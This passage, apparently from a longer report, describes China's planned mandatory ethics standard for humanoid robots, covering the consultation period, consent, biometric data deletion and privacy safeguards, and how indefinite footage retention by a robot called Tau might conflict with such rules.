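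China is at an earlier stage, but it is planning a standard specifically for humanoid robots. The state news agency Xinhua reported on 2 December 2026 that the industry ministry would seek comments from 3 to 9 December on a plan to write a mandatory standard for their ethical design. The ministry allows 18 months for the writing, according to ABC Color's *China prepara límites al "acompañamiento emocional excesivo" de robots humanoides* (2026).

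The planned standard would require informed consent, encrypted storage of biometric data, deletion within set time limits and irreversible erasure when a robot is scrapped. Tau keeps footage indefinitely, which would probably conflict with a similar deletion rule. Robots would also need "automatic safeguards in private settings" (Global Times, *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard*, 2026). Depending on how the ministry defines these safeguards, a robot might have to blur the video, stop recording or stay out of the room. The published summaries don't mention what a remote operator may see, so the final text could require any of these and still let the company keep the original video.
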